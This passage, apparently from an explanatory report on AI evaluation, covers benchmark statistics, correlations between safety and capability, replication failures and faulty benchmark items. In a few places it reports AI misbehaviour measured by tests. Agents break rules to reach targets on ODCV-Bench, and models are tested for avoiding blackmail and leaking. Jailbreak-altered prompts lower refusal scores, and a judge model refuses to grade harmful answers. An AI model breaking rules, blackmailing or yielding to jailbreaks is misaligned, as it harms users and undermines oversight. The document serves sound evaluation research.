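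The relationship may still exist despite this drop. By Fisher's method, the interval for 25 models runs from about −0.19 to 0.58, which includes both earlier estimates. The first estimate was not distinguishable from zero, and the study had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. Changing the metric moved the correlation more than adding models did. On the same 18 models, replacing specificity with recall, the share of unsafe records that a model catches, changed the correlation from +0.41 to −0.46.

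More test items would hardly have helped. On each test where Wang and colleagues could estimate it, the largest standard error of any model's score was between 13 and 25% of the spread between models. Noise of that size shrinks a correlation by at most about 6%.

Several findings held up. The most certain one follows from arithmetic and doesn't require testing any models. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines recall with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

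The benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the worst R-Judge specificity. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which makes weak models look safer than they are.

AgentHarm agreed with the jailbreak test, with a capability-adjusted correlation of +0.72 across 19 models. Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers to account for related models, which gave an interval of +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this agreement is expected. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and the interval would include zero if both were very safe on it.

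Capability correlated with success at the retail tasks at +0.60. None of the safety scores added detectable information about that success. But the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so this is weak evidence that they add nothing.

The audit supports the finding in *Safetywashing* that the choice of metric can decide whether a safety test tracks capability. On R-Judge, F1 has a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity has a correlation of only 0.16. But *Safetywashing* reported negative correlations with capability on its three jailbreak tests, from −0.28 to −0.43, whereas the audit found +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across an expanded panel of 41. The attacks and the models differ, so neither result refutes the other, but it is not safe to generalize that more capable models are easier to jailbreak.

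Other work also suggests that safety is not a single quantity that rises or falls with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Arena ratings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label tend to agree, while correlations between safety tests labeled "refusal" or "bias" are often near or below zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports mostly low correlations among nine of the *Safetywashing* benchmarks, apart from the three jailbreak tests. It reuses the original data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

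### What a small panel can support

Very strong relationships can be detected even with few models. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models as phone-using agents and found a correlation of 0.906 between capability and one safety measure. Fisher's method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.98. For another safety measure, the correlation was 0.239, with an interval of −0.56 to 0.81, which is too wide to show whether the relationship is positive or negative.

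A small panel can also prove that something happens at least once. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks. On ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to reach a target, Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved in 12% of runs and Grok 4.20 in 67%. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against Claude every time and against Grok 40% of the time. The confidence intervals are far apart on both benchmarks, so these two models are enough to prove that which model is safer can depend on the benchmark.

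Li and colleagues also make the broader claim that the four rankings are essentially unrelated. Their measure of overall agreement, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10. That makes strong agreement unlikely, but the result is based on only 11 models, and ten of them tied at zero on InjecAgent, so one of the four rankings contains almost no information.

Comparisons within a family avoid some of the problems of relatedness, because the models share much of their data and design. But they support conclusions only about that family, and each family has few models. If the scores of four models follow their order of size perfectly, the two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 8%, so four models cannot reach the usual 5% level. With five models in perfect order, the p-value is 2/120, or 1.7%. In the audit's expanded panel, the correlation between capability and avoidance of blackmail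 and leaking was −1.00 for Mistral's four models and +0.71 for Anthropic's five, and neither correlation is statistically significant.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers who have very few independent groups of models to describe the models they tested and not to generalize to others. A researcher who wants to generalize can run the same comparison in several families and count each family once. If the larger of two models scores higher in each of six unrelated families, the p-value is 2/64, or about 3%, with only 12 models.

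## How strong is the evidence from safety benchmarks?

Finding no harmful answers across a few hundred prompts is good evidence that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of similar requests. It is weak evidence about much rarer harms, and a test of that size usually can't show which of two fairly safe models is safer. Published scores are also hard to compare because developers rarely report results on the same safety tests, and scores with the same name can measure different things.

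### Two surveys of safety benchmarks

*AISafetyBenchExplorer*, the catalogue from the first section, lists 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, including 57 from 2023 alone. Only seven are in "Popular", the top of its four tiers. A benchmark qualifies for that tier by being a community standard or by attracting many citations, so being in it doesn't show how many models have been tested on the benchmark. The paper describes how the catalogue records each benchmark but not how its author searched for them, so 195 is not an estimate of how many exist.

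For *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) searched major machine-learning, language and AI-ethics conferences and a preprint library for papers whose title or abstract combined "benchmark" with a word such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial". They read the abstracts to check that each paper was in English and introduced a safety benchmark. They then classified the benchmarks in batches until they found no new practices, which happened at about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to study common practices, but it doesn't give a full count of safety benchmarks. Their definition of safety is also broad and covers many tests of social bias and privacy.

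Yu and colleagues report that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on yes-or-no proportions, such as the share of answers that are harmful, and that about 66% don't state which risks they leave out. Both figures reflect strict counting of benchmarks that received an intermediate mark, of which there were many. The 79% appears to include benchmarks that rely only partly on such proportions, and the 66% includes benchmarks that partly state the risks they omit. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat their exact counts as indications of a trend.

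A score that gives only the proportion of failures doesn't measure how bad each failure is. Two models that each fail on 2% of prompts get the same score, even if one makes rude remarks and the other explains how to build a weapon. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or similar sources.

The proportion of prompts a model refuses also doesn't reflect how often users make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of the sexual-content prompts and 85% of the violence and extremism prompts in one benchmark, but sexual content was over seven times as common in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of prompts the model didn't refuse by how common each category was, and estimate that it would go along with a sexual request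 in about 1.2% of all queries and a violent or extremist one in about 0.12%. These estimates are rough because WildChat's users aren't typical of all chatbot users.

### Same names and neglected repositories

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* also records how each benchmark defines its metrics. Three benchmarks report some kind of "safety score". NESSiE's measures whether a model avoids revealing forbidden information, CASTLE's is an equally weighted average of how well answers suit the safety needs of individual students, and MedSafetyBench's is a weighted medical score. A score of 80% on one has no particular relation to 80% on another.

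"Refusal rate" is even easier to misread. A high rate is good on benchmarks that measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, but bad on OR-Bench, which measures how often it refuses harmless ones.

The opposite problem occurs when one set of answers produces several metrics with different names. NESSiE has a safe score, a helpful score and a joint score for being both. The joint score is useful because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safe score but fail the joint test. But all three scores come from the same answers, so they aren't three separate tests. The catalogue gives examples of both problems but doesn't count how many of the 195 benchmarks have them.

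Many benchmarks get little upkeep after publication. The catalogue classes 137 of the 195 code repositories (70%) and 96 of the datasets (49%) as stale, though the paper doesn't define the term. An old repository can be harmless, because old and new scores are comparable only if the benchmark stays the same. But an unmaintained benchmark may have nobody to repair software that no longer runs or replace questions that have leaked into training data.

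Some makers stop updating their safety benchmarks but keep working on others. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in China, checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks and found too little follow-through. The makers of one, SuperCLUE-Safety, posted updates on their other benchmarks about once a week but had posted nothing about the safety benchmark since its release in September 2023.

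### What developers report

*SafetyPrompts*, a review of 144 open safety datasets, found that model releases and popular benchmarks used only a small fraction of them. It also found little consistency in which ones they used.

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index shows how little there is to compare. It has two tables of the results that developers reported for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. One covers nine capability tests, and the other covers nine tests of "responsible AI", such as BBQ (social bias), HarmBench (harmful requests) and Cybench (hacking skill).

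| Type of test | Cells | Filled | Empty | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 63 | 36 | 27 | 57% |
| Responsible AI | 63 | 5 | 58 | 8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has three of the five responsible-AI results, GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large have one each, and the other four models have none. GPT-5.2's result is on StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported. So of the 21 possible pairs of models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large could have a test in common.

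As with the release announcements in the second section, an empty cell means that the developer reported no score, though it may have run the test. Stanford HAI notes that developers test their models internally but rarely publish the results on shared benchmarks. HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, includes BBQ and HarmBench and has scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, so at least four of the 58 empty cells have a public score from someone other than the developer.

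Some public results can't be matched with the same models' results elsewhere. MLCommons, an industry consortium, published scores from a trial version of a test in which users deliberately try to get around a model's safeguards, but it identified the models only by number.

A developer that has already run a test can fill the cell at almost no cost by publishing the score. If nobody has run the test, someone has to pay for it. The table can't show how many of the other 54 cells are for tests that have already been run.

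### What HELM Safety and AILuminate cover

HELM Safety avoids gaps by running every test itself. Its first version, described in *HELM Safety* by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The last column of this table gives the range of scores for six leading models in a later version, as reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). A score of 1 is the safest.

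| Benchmark | What it tests | Prompts in the benchmark | Scores of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social bias in multiple-choice answers | 58,492 | 0.93–0.99 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Plainly dangerous requests | 100 | 0.92–1.00 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, including fraud and harassment | 321 | 0.40–0.98 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Attempts by testers to provoke harmful answers | 38,961 | 0.96–1.00 |
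| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 450 | 0.95–0.99 |

HELM Safety ranks models by their average score over its five benchmarks, but only HarmBench separates these six models by much. GPT-5 led Grok-4 by about 0.14 on average, and HarmBench accounted for 0.12 of that. The ranking therefore mostly reflects HarmBench, which has a few hundred prompts.

The leaderboard has since grown to 81 models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a reference page on the benchmark. The page also describes two versions of the test. HELM Safety sends models the harmful requests directly and grades the answers with its own classifier, while the original HarmBench combines the requests with 16 methods of getting around safeguards and uses a different classifier. A developer's score from the original version therefore can't be compared with HELM's.

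Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on direct requests and on versions that a program had altered to get past refusals. Scores were 26% lower on average with the altered requests. Claude 3 Haiku fell from second to fourth in the ranking, and GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second.

*AILuminate*, MLCommons' safety benchmark, covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, privacy, hate and bad specialist advice in fields like health or law. It is much larger than most safety tests. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Keeping the official prompts private makes it harder for developers to train a model on them.

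AILuminate grades models on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that a good grade means a system seems no riskier, within what the benchmark tests, than a set of reference models available today, not that it is free of risk. MLCommons also warns of "considerable variance" in the results, because it could have chosen other prompts and because automatic graders make mistakes. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested across the AILuminate family of benchmarks, so AILuminate provides more shared coverage than developers' own reports do.

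### Comparing two models that rarely fail

Safety tests of good models record very few harmful answers, which makes the models hard to compare statistically. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a 400-prompt test will produce about four. A model with half that rate will produce about two, and chance can easily reverse the ranking.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts such a comparison needs. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, and the harm rates in the paper are assumptions rather than measurements of particular models. The calculation is a version of the sample-size formula from the third section:

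n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' harm rates, and n is the number of prompts for each model. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, has a z_α of 1.645. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. If the harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, then

n = 6.18 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.000025 ≈ 3,680

A two-sided test, which would also detect a worsening, needs about 4,670. Most safety benchmarks are far smaller and have low power. The power figures below come from Kaur's simulations, except those in the last row, which come from the formula.

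| Prompts per model | Harmful answers expected at 1% | Harmful answers expected at 0.5% | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 15% |
| 400 (HarmBench) | 4 | 2 | 19% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 5.2 | 2.6 | 23% |
| 2,100 | 21 | 10.5 | 59% |
| 3,680 | 37 | 18 | 80% |

The formula gives slightly higher power for the small tests (20% for 400 prompts and 24% for 520) because it is less accurate when there are so few harmful answers. Either way, if a developer halved its model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test of this size would miss the improvement about four times in five.

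The number of prompts needed to detect a drop in the failure rate depends heavily on the starting rate. Detecting a drop from 8% to 4% takes only about 430 prompts, so existing benchmarks can track common failures, but detecting a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 37,000.

Kaur's calculation doesn't use pairing. In the best case for a paired comparison, the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails. The comparison would then need about 1,300 prompts, still more than twice as many as AdvBench contains.

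AILuminate's official test has enough prompts to detect a drop in the overall rate of unsafe responses from 1% to 0.5%. But if its 12,000 prompts are spread evenly over the 12 hazards, each hazard has about 1,000, and the power to detect the same drop within any one hazard is only about 36%.

Grading errors make it even harder to compare models on rare harms. If the automatic judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the two models' measured rates become about 2% and 1.5% instead of 1% and 0.5%, and detecting the difference takes about 8,600 prompts instead of 3,680. The same judge errors would have little effect for a model that fails on a third of prompts.

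Judges can also miss harm systematically. Kaiyom and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to grade harmful answers. On the most difficult combination of model and benchmark, it graded only 73% of them. Dropping the ungraded answers would make the tested model look safer than it was. Kaiyom's team instead chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges, which graded at least 99.8% of the same answers.

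### What a clean result proves

Evaluators often want to know whether one model's harm rate is acceptably low, without comparing it to another's. This is an easier question. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate p, the probability that it gives none on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

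p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model gives no harmful answers on n prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate of harmful answers is about 3/n. For 520 prompts, that is about 0.58%, and the exact formula gives 0.57%. If the true rate were just below that bound, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. For a model that gives no harmful answers on the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests, the upper bound is about 3%.

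Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks overlook how much a clean result, one with no harmful answers, can establish. The next table gives the probability that a model with a given harm rate produces such a result.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the probability below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 78% | 59% | 12% | 2,995 |
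| 0.01% | 98% | 95% | 81% | 29,956 |

A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts, by giving a harmful answer, would get through 520 prompts without a failure about 7% of the time, while a model that fails on 1% would almost never do so. A result with no failures is therefore about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which is substantial evidence for it. A single failure in 520 prompts would still favour the lower rate by about seven to one, because a 1% rate would usually produce around five.

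The same test is nearly useless at lower failure rates. A clean result on 520 prompts is only 1.3 times as likely from a model that fails 0.05% of the time as from one that fails 0.1%. A benchmark could therefore be good evidence about insults but almost none about help with mass-casualty weapons, if such help is much rarer. Kaur doesn't claim to know how rare it is.

One dangerous answer that testers can reproduce is enough to show that a model is capable of giving it, however rarely it does. A benchmark run with no failures can't rule out that capability.

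For rare harms, Kaur recommends better testing methods rather than ever larger sets of prompts. Suppose a team of expert testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. The team would then be nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, with no harmful responses, to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. However, the team's success rates are invented, and measuring them for a real team would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

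### Related prompts and overlapping tests

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. But benchmark makers often write a few dozen basic requests and then vary the wording or fill in a template, so safety prompts come in groups, like DROP's questions about shared passages.

Under the formula for clustered samples in the previous section, 520 prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide roughly as much information as 270 independent prompts. In groups of 25, they provide roughly as much as 150. The formula is designed for averages and overstates the loss for a clean result. Under a beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for this purpose, the groups of 25 would raise the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.2%.

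Repeated answers to one prompt don't count as independent either, as the third section explained. As an example, Kaur cites Anthropic's report that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. That is a rate of 1.2%, with a confidence interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

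The same problem arises when evaluators combine results from several benchmarks. Suppose a model has no failures on one test of 520 prompts and another of 400. If the 920 prompts are unrelated, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.33%. If half of the smaller test repeats requests from the larger one, only 720 requests are different, and the bound is about 0.42%. If the smaller test contains nothing new, the bound stays at 0.57%, and the extra 400 prompts show only how consistently the model answers the same requests.

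The overlap between real benchmarks is hard to measure. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and concluded that the two benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant range of requests. The evidence for redundancy is mixed, because by the paper's distance measures the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the real queries. The comparison does suggest that neither benchmark resembles ordinary use. Both may still resemble requests from malicious users, as their makers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to check them against.

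Two benchmarks with different prompts may still not provide independent evidence if they share a judge or measure the same behaviour. AIR-Bench, another Stanford leaderboard, tests whether models refuse requests in categories taken from government regulations and company policies. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), the six models in the HELM Safety table rank in almost the same order on AIR-Bench, with GPT-5 first at 0.93 and Grok-4 last at 0.40. GPT-5's lead on HELM Safety is therefore less likely to be an accident of the prompts. But both leaderboards mainly reward refusing risky requests, and GPT-4o was a judge for AIR-Bench and for the first version of HELM Safety. If GPT-4o tends to overlook a certain kind of harmful answer, both sets of scores could contain the same error, and adding more prompts graded by the same judge wouldn't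 reveal it.

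## How often are results repeated and benchmarks checked for errors?

Nobody seems to have counted how often evaluators rerun published results, but most results come without the settings needed to rerun them. Robotics researchers who reran 11 published results mostly got similar scores, but only after working out settings that the papers had left out. Systematic checks of benchmark questions are uncommon, even for popular benchmarks, and the few that exist have found many errors.

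### One model with two scores on MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's model LLaMA 65B scored far lower there on MMLU than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard used a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, which gave the model 48.8%. HELM's harness gave it 63.7%. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the leaderboard's staff ran eight models through both harnesses and through the code of MMLU's original makers. These are five of the results:

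| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

All three programs used the same multiple-choice questions and showed the model five solved examples first. Their prompts differed slightly. For instance, only the EleutherAI harness left out the line naming the subject. The programs also had different rules for deciding what the model had answered:

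- The original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest.
- HELM took whatever the model was most likely to write next, so a model that preferred some other word to any of the four letters got the question wrong.
- The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the complete options, meaning each letter followed by the full text of the answer.

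Hugging Face didn't vary these features one at a time, so we can't tell from its results how much of the gap came from the prompt. Scoring the full text is the more likely cause, because the original code and HELM also used slightly different prompts from each other and still gave almost the same scores.

The EleutherAI harness and HELM gave the same models different MMLU scores, and no simple correction would convert one set into the other. The harness scored LLaMA 65B 15 points lower than HELM did, but Falcon 7B seven points higher. It also ranked Falcon 40B first, although both of the larger LLaMA models beat it under HELM and the original MMLU code. More questions wouldn't have removed these differences, since MMLU already has about 14,000 and its sampling error is under half a point. Contributors to the harness later changed it to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning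 every model on the leaderboard.

Two programs can also report different numbers for identical model behaviour. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues found that the same predictions by Llama-2-7B on a standard text gave a perplexity of 5.47 when the program averaged over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and 8.79 when it averaged over whole words.

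### Rerunning HELM's results

HELM publishes the individual answers behind its scores, so other researchers can check a rerun question by question. Batzner and colleagues reran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 HELM benchmarks. They matched questions by text and reference answer, then counted how often a question's official and new scores were identical.

The matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, meaning that the official record and the rerun had questions in common. The scores for those questions still differed on several benchmarks.

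All three failures were on Entity Matching, in which a model judges whether two product listings describe the same item. Both records had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but they had no questions in common. HELM draws the questions at random from a table, using a fixed seed so that every run should draw the same ones. A newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed drew different questions. Anyone who matched the records by ID would have compared answers to unrelated questions.

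The largest disagreement on matched questions was in a test of simple logical reasoning. Pythia officially scored zero because a fault in the setup left its answers blank. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the end of the answer, so the software discarded the rest. In the rerun, which used different software to run the model, Pythia's answers weren't blank and scored above zero.

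On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the old and new scores for each model agreed on about 92% of questions. Some disagreement is normal because HELM runs this test at a temperature of 1.0. The official record also kept only one answer per question, while the rerun kept five. If the changes are equally likely to raise or lower a score, most of them cancel out, and the total score on a 1,000-question test would typically move by less than a percentage point.

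Smaller differences remained, mostly in Pythia's answers, and the researchers couldn't establish the cause. It might have been the software that ran the model or a slightly different copy of the model. The audit covers only small models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can't repeat a test of a commercial model once its developer has withdrawn the model.

### Missing settings

To repeat a test, an evaluator needs to know how the first evaluator ran it. In the Every Eval Ever store, 98% of results lack the name of the inference platform, the online service that ran the model. Some of these gaps are harmless, because the store has a separate field for models that evaluators ran on their own computers. But on average across the store's 31 reporting formats, only 23% of results include the temperature.

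The 98% is a share of all results, while the 23% is an average across formats, each weighted equally regardless of how many results it contributed. With formats weighted equally, the platform is present in 27% of results instead of 2%, so the formats that contribute the most results must tend to omit it. The temperature may likewise be missing from more than 77% of individual results.

Benchmark makers often omit the software needed to replicate their results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with replication scripts. No more than ten included repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance.

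### One wrong setting in a robot test

Choi and colleagues measured how much a missing setting can matter by rerunning six robot-control models on up to three simulated benchmarks. Of the 18 model-benchmark pairs, 11 had a public version of the model that they could test.

On LIBERO, a set of household-style tasks for a robot arm, the model X-VLA succeeded 97.8% of the time. Its success rate fell to 42% when the software took the robot's position from the wrong source, and to 0% when the software confused a movement's destination with the change from the current position. Both are lists of seven numbers, so the mistake isn't visible in the data. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, had its success rate on LIBERO's longer tasks fall from 95% to 56% because of a different formula for converting rotations.

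GR00T N1.6 scored 0% on SimplerEnv because it needed the position of the robot's hand, which the public version of the simulator doesn't supply. The researchers wrote a patch that raised its score to 59.7%, still eight points below the published figure.

With the settings corrected, all six LIBERO scores were within about two points of the published ones. Some gaps on SimplerEnv were larger. The model DB-CogACT scored six points below its published score, but that version of the test has only 24 attempts at each of four tasks, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

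A low score in a rerun is weak evidence that the original score was wrong. X-VLA scored 42% in a rerun because the people repeating the test made a mistake. They found such mistakes by comparing their program's intermediate values with those from the developers' code. Without that code, they might have concluded that the published score was exaggerated.

### What the makers of benchmarks check

A rerun with the right settings will reproduce any errors in the benchmark itself. *Measuring what matters*, the Oxford review from the first section, examined how well benchmark makers support their claims. The reviewers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language, published up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

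The 16% already mentioned as using statistical tests includes benchmarks whose makers only estimated uncertainty. Of the 445 benchmarks, 53.4% had makers who offered evidence that the benchmark measures what they say it measures, and 35.2% had makers who compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities. For 12.3%, the makers took all their items from readily available data. Standard errors are hard to interpret for these benchmarks because their items aren't a random sample.

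These percentages are approximate because the experts sometimes disagreed. *Measuring what matters* reports an average agreement of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, for 46 papers that two experts reviewed separately. The review covers only papers accepted by leading conferences, so benchmarks in general may do worse. The experts recorded what each paper reported and did not test whether the answer keys were right.

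### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

Checking every answer key by hand takes a lot of work, because a benchmark can have thousands of items in dozens of specialized fields. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' past answers to decide which items an expert should look at first.

They start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average contains everything the test can reveal about a model's ability, then the chance of a correct answer must follow a formula called the Rasch model:

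P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. A more able model is more likely to get each item right, so success on one item should never correlate negatively with success on another or with the total score.

A wrong answer key can break this pattern. Strong models lose the point for giving the correct answer, while some weaker models gain it by making the same mistake as the key. The item then has a low or negative correlation with the rest of the test. The researchers calculate each item's average correlation with all the others, using a correlation measure designed for right-or-wrong answers, and send the 50 most suspicious items to an expert.

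The method needs many models because each model gives only one answer per item. Suppose a sound item has a true correlation of 0.3 with the total score. Fisher's method from the fifth section, which is only approximate for right-or-wrong answers, gives about a 10% chance that the observed correlation is negative with 20 models and a 0.3% chance with 80. On a benchmark with 1,000 such items, an expert would have to check about 100 false alarms with 20 models and about three with 80.

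Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, since related models tend to make the same mistakes. Few new benchmarks come close to that. Even popular ones can fall short when few individual answers are recorded. Stanford AIMS Lab's record for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, covers 1,792 items and 19 models but has only 39% of the possible answers, or about seven per item.

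### What the flagged items contained

Experts reviewed the 50 items that a method for finding faulty items flagged as most suspicious on each of nine benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams), parts of MMLU and the safety test AIR-Bench. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed that 42 of the 50 items (84%) were faulty.

The benchmarks contained several kinds of errors. In a Thai exam, image-to-text software had misread a 7 as a 3, which removed the correct answer from the options. Some medical questions referred to a missing photograph or chart. In an AIR-Bench prompt for a character based on a negative stereotype, "bird" was slang for a woman. Models that interpreted the word literally wrote harmless stories about birds and got better safety scores than models that interpreted it correctly.

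On GSM8K, the grader marked "$7" as correct and "$7.00" as wrong. The researchers also had OpenAI's model o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions and checked its verdicts by hand. About 30 questions had a fault, but roughly 28 of these faults were grading problems in HELM's software, which another harness might not have. Only about one question was ambiguous, and about one had a wrong answer key.

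The experts checked only the most suspicious items, so the error rate in a random sample would be far lower than 84%. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports that 5% of benchmarks could have serious flaws, but in the paper, 5% is the share of GSM8K questions that are invalid. Even that number is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper counts 88 invalid questions out of 997, or about 9%.

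The method also misses some errors and flags some sound items. If every model gives the same answer to an item, its scores can't correlate with anything, so the method can't detect a wrong answer key. An item that tests an unusual skill may look faulty only because the models that are good at it do poorly on other items.

A small share of errors matters most when the best models are nearly tied. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K in which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. When models answer almost every item correctly, faulty items can account for a large part of their remaining failures, so the ranking may mostly reflect which models happened to match the faulty answer keys.

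### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 expert-written questions intended to be too hard for the leading models of the time. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organized it. In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published a review of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Baack and colleagues quote the review as finding that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence.

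*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used one of its agents and independent experts to check 321 of the exam's questions. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The 321 questions are about an eighth of the exam, so the result doesn't show that the same share of the whole exam is wrong. Mathematics makes up a much larger part, and its answers are easier to settle.

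The exam's makers responded by revising their paper and adding their own review, which found that experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of questions in a similar subset covering biology, chemistry and health. Counting every question that at least one expert disputed raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must disagree before an answer counts as wrong. Both sides found a much higher error rate in this part of the exam than the 5% to 9% estimated for GSM8K.

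The makers of Humanity's Last Exam probably made errors more common by keeping only questions that leading models failed. A model will nearly always fail a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions had wrong answers and models could solve 80% of the sound ones. Out of every 100 submissions, the filter would keep 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 21%. Careful reviewers could have removed the faulty ones, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

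These errors had little effect on comparisons between models while models were failing most of the exam, because a wrong answer in the key lowers every model's score by about the same amount. The errors matter more as scores rise. If 29% of the key's answers to the chemistry and biology questions are wrong, a model that answered all of those questions correctly would score about 71% on them, and a model that scored higher would have to be giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

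FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions, but developers kept reporting scores on the exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 release announcements came after the critical review. Less than half the year was left, so developers were mentioning the exam more often than before. They may have thought a flawed score was still worth reporting if their competitors reported it too. The announcements don't show whether developers knew about the errors.

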